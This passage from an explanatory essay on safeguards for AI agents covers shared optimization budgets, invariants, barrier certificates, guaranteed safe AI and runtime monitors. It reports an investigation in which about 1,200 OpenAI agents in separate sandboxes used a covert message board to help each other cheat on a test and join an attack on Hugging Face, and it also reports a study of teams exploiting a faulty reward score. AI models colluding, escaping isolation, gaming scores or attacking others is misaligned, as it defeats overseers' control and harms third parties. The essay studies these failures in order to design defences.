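The filters from privacy accounting also work for many users at once. In *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023) proved that filters and odometers remain valid when analysts start new interactive mechanisms while others are still running and choose each one's privacy-loss limit as they go. An analyst can then use little of the privacy budget on exploration and save most of it for detailed questions. The system must be able to verify that each mechanism meets its stated limit.

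Regehr and colleagues note that concurrent accounting is necessary when a system serves several parties and can't put their queries in a single order. They also describe long-running systems in which analysts keep reassessing how much privacy budget to allocate to each query. Allocating this budget resembles scheduling processor time, except that the budget a task uses isn't available again when the task finishes.

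At current scales, a shared optimization budget leaves little for each agent. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Seven nats divided among 30,000 agents is about 0.00023 nats each. An agent that used its share on a single choice between two equally likely options could pick the better one 50.012% of the time.

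The table compares three ways to divide 7 nats when each agent makes one such choice. In every case, the agents together can raise the probability of any event by a factor of at most 1,097.

| Division | Optimized choices | Chance of the better option | Extra good choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30,000 | 50.012% | 3.5 |
| Nearly everything to the ten agents with most need | 10 | 100% | 5 |
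| Central ledger, with agents choosing in turn | about 24,000 on average | 51.08% | 259 |

If the budget is split equally, the agents don't need to communicate once they are running, and an agent that loses its connection can keep using its share. But most shares are too small to be useful, and an agent with a routine task may leave its share unused while another needs more.

Dividing the budget by need can put it where optimization is most valuable, but the designer must decide how to measure need. If the agents' world model is used to estimate how much each hospital would gain, the budget will tend to go where the model overestimates the gain most, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Measuring need by facts from outside the model, such as the number of patients or recent shortages, is probably safer.

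A central ledger keeps one running total for all the agents. It does much better than equal shares in the table because it records the log ratio of each action taken. An agent that picks the worse option lowers the total, and the next agent can use the difference. With equal shares, each agent has to allow for its own largest ratio and can't use what another leaves unspent. As with a single agent's running budget, only weak optimizers gain from this. In about 60% of cases, the ledger still reaches 7 nats before all 30,000 agents have chosen, and the remaining agents must follow the reference policy.

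The ledger must also handle simultaneous requests. Suppose 1 nat remains and two agents each want to take an action with a log ratio of 0.69. If both check the balance before either records its action, both proceed and the total exceeds the budget by 0.39 nats. To prevent this, each agent can reserve its largest possible log ratio before it draws an action and release the unused part afterwards. In the table's example, only 327 agents could hold reservations at once when the ledger opens. The others would have to wait or follow the reference policy.

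An agent may also spend early because it expects the others to use up the budget. A designer can combine the methods by giving each agent a small guaranteed share and keeping the rest in the ledger for unusual needs. The ledger has to be outside the agents' control, because an agent that could edit it could hide what the group had spent. If the ledger fails, the agents should return to the reference policy.

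Central checks on this scale seem feasible. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before execution, usually within seconds. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or over 370 per second. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts per week for further review and that people examine about 50 of them. Neither account describes a divergence budget, and calculating divergences would also require the reference policy's probabilities.

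A joint budget for a billion decisions would be useless if it covered everything, because a budget of 7 nats would allow only 7 billionths of a nat per decision. It could work if it covered a narrower set of actions. If 1,000 hospitals can harm each other only by emptying the warehouse, their ledger might record the size of each order and ignore the brand and delivery time. Leaving out those details is valid only if they don't affect how much a pharmacist would order. Otherwise, an agent could use them to create a situation in which even the reference policy places large orders.

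### Isolated agents that communicated

Agents in separate environments don't necessarily act independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation published that August by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents ran in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them. They used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test, and about 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The board worked through an internal storage service, and more than 50 agents had posted on it within a few hours of the first message. Some agents ended their own runs to collect information for the others.

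Suppose a designer had tested such agents one at a time and found that each had a 1% chance of joining an attack. If the agents were independent, 12 of 1,200 would join on average, and the chance of 50 or more joining would be less than one in a quadrillion. That calculation doesn't hold if the agents can recruit each other. The investigation covered about a week and concerned mainly one internal model, so it can't show how often groups of agents coordinate. But it is strong evidence that separate sandboxes don't guarantee independence.

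### Training a team on one score

Park's Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, tested whether a team exploits a faulty score more than a single agent does. Three language-model agents solved programming problems together in a shared chat. A smaller model read the chat and the code and gave a score between 0 and 1 as the reward. Real tests measured whether the code worked, but training did not use their results.

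Park compared three ways to turn the score into a reward for each agent. The first gave every agent the whole team's score. The second had the smaller model grade each agent separately. The third, counterfactual credit, replaced one agent's contribution with a fresh sample, kept the others' fixed, and rewarded the agent for the difference in score. The table gives averages over five training runs, evaluated on 50 new problems, with standard errors for the gap between the score and the true pass rate.

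| Training | True pass rate | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, separate grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The team with a shared score had a larger gap than the single agent, but the difference is smaller than its standard error, so the project doesn't establish that working in a team increases the exploitation of a score. The evidence that counterfactual credit reduces exploitation is somewhat better. It may help because, if all three agents write persuasive but useless text, replacing one agent's part barely changes the score, so none of them earns much for it. An agent whose contribution alone fooled the scoring model would still get credit.

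Park also concludes that the effect of the credit rule grows with training, but the figures don't clearly support this. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 with counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 with separate grades, so the difference between the two hardly changed. The project used only one pair of models and one kind of task. Counterfactual credit also needs an extra evaluation for each agent in every episode.

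Park cites a related 2026 study by Shen and colleagues on organizations of agents that each behave as intended on their own. The study found that the organizations produced more effective solutions than individual agents did, but that these solutions were less in line with their designers' intentions. According to Park's summary, the cause was how the agents divided and coordinated the work, not any single agent's aims.

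## Step-by-step checks that do guarantee a whole trajectory

The limits described so far restrict how strongly an agent selects among its options. A designer can instead check where each action leads and let the agent optimize without limit among the actions that pass. The hospital agent could then always place the highest-scoring order that passes. Some of these checks protect a whole year of orders, but the most obvious one has the same weakness as a per-decision limit on selection.

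### Small risks over many decisions

The obvious check is a cap on the probability of harm at each decision. If the cap is one in a million, every decision is at the cap and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm in three million decisions is

$$1-\big(1-10^{-6}\big)^{3{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.95$$

A thousand hospitals that each place 1,000 orders a year get there in three years.

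*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, gives each proposed action a risk score and executes the action only if the score is below a threshold. The designer sets the threshold to limit the expected rate of harmful executed actions per step. With a limit of 1%, an agent that takes 100 steps could still execute one harmful action on average.

A designer who doesn't know whether the risks are independent can use the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. Write H_t for the event that decision t causes harm:

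$$P(H_1\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }H_T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(H_t)$$

The right side is the average number of harms per run. Each run that contains harm adds at least one to the total, so the chance of such a run can't exceed that average. For 1,000 decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the bound is 1 in 1,000. For three million decisions it is 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Shared errors can make the true chance much lower than the bound by concentrating the harms in a few runs.

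### Dividing a risk allowance

Engineers also use the union bound to work backward from a total risk limit to individual ones. In chance-constrained planning, a planner minimizes a cost function while keeping the total probability of breaking any constraint below a limit. It splits that limit into individual allowances that sum to no more than the total. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits this reformulation to Prékopa, and the idea of choosing the split, called risk allocation, to Ono and Williams. Risk allocation allows more risk where doing so reduces the cost function most.

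Suppose the hospital accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious shortage over 1,000 orders. An equal split allows each order a one in a million chance. If ten of the orders are emergencies, the planner could instead allow one in ten million for each of the other 990 orders and about 9 in 100,000 for each emergency order, which is 90 times its equal share. Under either split, the chances add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

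The agent can also revise the split as it goes, if it calculates each risk from everything that has happened so far and the running total never exceeds the allowance. The chance of any harm is then at most the expected value of that total. Unlike with some of the privacy filters, this flexibility doesn't loosen the guarantee. But the agent must carry the total over whenever it makes a new plan. If it replans after every order with a fresh allowance of 1 in 1,000, and each plan uses the whole allowance on the next order, the chance of a shortage over 1,000 orders is up to 63%. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) divides risk the same way in a controller that chooses the allowances as it runs.

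### A safe set that the agent never leaves

Suppose a refrigerator holds 100 boxes of insulin, patients use between 0 and 20 boxes a day, and an evening order arrives the next morning. If the evening stock is s and the order is x, the check permits the order only if

$$20\;\le\;s+x\;\le\;100$$

The delivery then fits into the refrigerator and covers the next day's use, and the following evening's stock is again between 0 and 100. The agent has at least one permitted order from any stock in that range, because it can always order enough to fill the refrigerator. So the refrigerator never overflows and the insulin never runs out, however many orders the agent places.

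A condition of this kind is an inductive invariant. It holds at the start, every permitted action preserves it, and a permitted action is always available. No probability of failure accumulates across steps, and the guarantee holds however the agent chooses among permitted orders. An unlimited optimizer with a badly wrong score could waste a great deal of money, but it couldn't cause either of the two failures the check covers.

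Designers can easily forget that the agent needs a permitted action at every step. Suppose deliveries take two days, and one evening there are ten boxes in stock and none on the way. No rule has been broken, but patients may need 20 boxes the next day, and no order can arrive in time. A check that looks only for failures today would let the agent reach this state. The invariant has to rule it out earlier by also counting the boxes on the way.

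### Certificates that allow some risk

Many systems have no set of states that they are certain to stay in. For these, a designer can use a supermartingale certificate, also called a barrier certificate, which works like a danger score. It gives every state x a value V(x) that is never negative and is at least L in every state that counts as a failure. From any state, the expected value after the next step is at most c higher than the present value. If V₀ is the value at the start, then

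$$P(\text{failure within }T\text{ steps})\;\le\;\frac{V_0+cT}{L}$$

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, use this bound to verify systems over a fixed number of steps. With V₀ = 0.01, c = 0.00001, L = 1 and T = 1,000, the chance of failure is at most 0.01 + 0.01, or 2%. With c = 0, the bound would stay at 1% for any number of steps.

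The bound follows from adding to V an allowance for the remaining steps, which starts at cT and shrinks by c at each step. The expected sum never rises, because V gains at most c per step on average while the allowance loses c. The sum starts at V₀ + cT and is at least L when a failure occurs, so L times the chance of failure can't exceed V₀ + cT. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives a short proof of a similar bound.

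A cap on harm per decision is the crudest certificate, with V equal to 0 before any harm and 1 afterwards. Then c is the cap and the formula is the union bound. A better V rises as the system approaches danger and falls as it retreats. Suppose a shelf holds at most ten boxes of a drug and starts full. Each day the stock falls by one box with probability 25%, and otherwise rises by one if there is room. Let V be 3^(−s), where s is the number of boxes, so that V is 1 for an empty shelf and 1/59,049 for a full one. On a partly filled shelf the expected next value is

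$$0.25\times 3V+0.75\times\frac{V}{3}=V$$

On a full shelf the stock can't rise, so V increases by 0.5V on average, or about 0.0000085. Using this increase as c, the chance that the shelf is ever empty within 1,000 days is at most 0.85%, and the true figure is about 0.55%. A single cap on each day's risk of running out would have to be 25%, the risk when one box is left, which gives no useful bound over 1,000 days.

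The example also shows why a certificate often needs a positive c. The stock keeps fluctuating, so the hospital's shelf will eventually be empty. Jagtap and colleagues note that earlier certificates without a time limit assumed a stable system whose random disturbances vanish at its resting point. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) relaxes the one-step condition by combining it with k-induction, a method of reasoning over several steps at a time, and can still give guarantees without a time limit.

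One natural choice of V is the chance of eventual disaster if a trusted fallback took over now. This chance stays constant on average while the fallback acts, so the agent can take actions that raise it, up to a fixed total increase. Calculating the exact chance may be impossible with 10^50 stockroom states, but an upper bound is enough. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves that one common type of certificate gives an upper bound on the exact failure probability at every stage.

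### When the model behind the check is wrong

Each of these checks predicts the next state, so each needs a world model. Let h be the largest total-variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. By the same argument as for two policies, the probability of any event over T steps differs between the model and the real world by at most 1−(1−h)^T, which is never more than Th.

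This is a version of the simulation lemma, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces to Kearns and Singh. The table uses T = 1,000 and h = 0.00001.

| Check at each step | Chance of failure if the model is right | Chance of failure with model error |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability at most 0.00001 | at most 1% | at most 2% |
| Inductive invariant | 0 | at most 1% |
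| Certificate with V₀ = 0.01, c = 0.00001 and L = 1 | at most 2% | at most 3% |

With h = 0.001, model error alone could cause a failure in 63% of runs, so an invariant that always holds in the model may protect the hospital for only a short time.

The original lemma, which concerns average rewards, is looser than necessary because it counts a new share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap. With h = 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. The old bound allows an error of 99, and theirs allows 49.7. They also construct a case that reaches the new bound, in which the real system stays in a good state forever but the model predicts a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a bad state. A better proof therefore can't reduce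 the bound, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how developers train the model.

### Where the error bound has to hold

The lemma requires h to cover every state and action, but a test on past data measures only an average. Suppose the world model is perfect except in one situation, where it is always wrong, and pharmacists encounter that situation once in 100,000 orders. The average error on their records is 0.00001, which looks like the h in the table. But if an agent steers into that situation, the model's error there is 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma for errors measured on past data, with an extra term for the divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

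Limits on selection are useful even when the agent has a verifier. If the agent visits no situation more than ten times as often as the pharmacists do, its average model error is at most 0.0001 per order, so over 1,000 orders the error adds at most 10 percentage points to the chance of failure. Without such a limit, the records give no bound. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, argues more generally that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can enter at many stages between observation and action.

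An optimizer can also select for plans that pass the check. If a flaw in the model lets a few unsafe plans pass and those plans score highest, perhaps because they skip costly deliveries, an unlimited optimizer picks one every time. The insulin check has this weakness if it counts boxes without accounting for when they spoil. An agent that saves money by placing large, infrequent orders keeps stock as long as it can, so far fewer than 20 of the 20 boxes in the refrigerator may be usable.

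A verified plan is therefore only as safe as the verifier's model of it is accurate. The verifier should use a separate, more cautious model than the one that produces the scores, such as one that counts any box past a conservative date as spoiled.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems around such checks. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the chance that it fails. They want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because this relieves optimization pressure on the specification. The pressure from the system's main task remains.

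According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. A shorter period is easier to verify, but renewing the guarantee doesn't stop the risk from accumulating. In the earlier example, ten periods of 1,000 steps with a 2% risk each carry a total risk of about 18%, while a single certificate for all 10,000 steps gives 11%. Renewal helps if the developer uses the pause to correct the model, or refuses to continue from a state where V has risen. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check for signs that the model is inaccurate, and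 a trustworthy backup system for cases like a self-driving car, where switching off the controller would be dangerous.

A common objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can list possible human behaviours without assigning them probabilities and require the proof to cover all of them, as the insulin example does with demand. They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second reply seems weaker, because a verifier needs accurate predictions wherever any permitted plan might lead, whereas an agent needs them only along the plan it chooses. Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

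*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among its priorities and describes world models with formal guarantees as still hard to build.

### Harm bounds from cautious theories

If nobody knows which model is right, a verifier can use several. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps a set of theories that remain plausible given the data and uses the highest probability of harm under any of them. The method resembles the pessimistic imitator that asks for help. If the true theory has some prior weight and the plausibility threshold is low enough, then with probability at least 1−δ, the estimate is at or above the true harm probability at every step.

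The phrase "at any step" covers the accuracy of the estimates, not the total harm. If the guardrail rejects every action whose estimated harm probability exceeds C, each decision can still carry a risk of C. Bengio and colleagues calculate that a harm probability of 0.1 per action gives about a 93% chance of death over 25 steps. From their theorem and the union bound, we can derive a guarantee for the whole trajectory:

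$$P(\text{any harm in }T\text{ steps})\;\le\;\delta+TC$$

The failure probability δ is counted only once, because the theorem covers all steps together. With δ = 0.01, C = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, the total is 2%.

One experiment tested guardrails in a game with ten options and at most 25 turns. An option exploded and ended the game if its reward was too high, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. Even a guardrail that knew the true harm probabilities allowed frequent deaths at a per-turn limit of C = 0.1, as the calculation predicts. Splitting a total risk of 1% equally across 25 turns would require C = 0.0004. When the cautious guardrail kept a large set of theories, there were few deaths, but it rejected almost every action.

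In their game, the episode ends safely if the guardrail rejects every action, but the hospital agent has no such safe way to stop. If "harm" means only a bad next state, the guardrail may approve a series of orders that are each harmless but together leave the stockroom in a state where no order is safe. The designer has to define harm over a longer period or add the invariant's requirement that a permitted action always exists. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimator. They also warn that a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm may fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records.

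In a related proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a non-agentic "Scientist AI" would estimate the harm from another system's actions and reject risky ones. A later paper on the same programme, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), sets one threshold, α, for each released prediction and another, A_safe, for the added risk over the whole deployment. Both thresholds apply to the increase in the log-odds of harm compared with a system that always abstains. If 1,000 releases each added 0.01 to the log-odds and the increases summed, a one-in-a-million risk would rise to about 2%, even though every release passed a threshold slightly above 0.01. According to the paper, cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. LawZero, which is developing the Scientist AI, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and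 says that it doesn't by itself cover misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

### Checking the certificate during operation

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests a deployed system's certificate with a monitor that places bets against it. The monitor's wealth starts at 1. At each step, the wealth grows if V rises by more than the certificate allows on average, and shrinks otherwise. If the certificate is correct, no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

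One example from Giacobbe and colleagues is a robot that climbs a hill and, according to the model, slips back on a quarter of its steps. If it actually slips on half of them, a monitor with well-chosen stakes needs about 35 steps to reach 100. If it slips on 26% of them, the monitor needs about 17,000. The guarantee covers only false alarms. Their experiments assess how well the monitor detects real violations. A monitor that learns from repeated small deviations gives no warning of a single irreversible one.

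*DreamGuard* (2026) takes a less formal approach for language-model agents. It uses a learned world model to score both the immediate hazard of an action and the risk accumulated over the actions so far. Accumulated risk is the right quantity to track, but a learned score doesn't bound it the way a certificate does.

### What a verifier can cover

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verifier fails to certify some compliant cases once they are complex enough. Valid certificates remain sound despite both results. A designer can permit only the actions the verifier certifies and use a verified fallback otherwise.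 The agent must then forgo some safe actions, and this loss could be large for a very capable agent.

The most practical checks may be narrow ones that need little knowledge of the world. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves invariants at the interface through which an agent acts. Such a proof could ensure that no order exceeds 100 boxes, however the agent works internally, but not that the drugs stay fresh. The guarantee holds only if all of the agent's effects pass through the verified interface. An unplanned channel can break that condition, such as the internal storage service through which the OpenAI agents communicated. The proof also covers only a formal model of the software, not the running program.

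Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funded work on guaranteed safe AI, has moved in this direction. ARIA (2025) said it had dropped the second phase of a planned machine-learning effort, partly because frontier models were improving at software research faster than expected, and that it would probably have selected no team. The revised thesis in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* centres on an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts. ARIA expects early efforts to focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can specify much of the relevant world exactly, so h can be far smaller than in a model of patients, suppliers and spoiling drugs.
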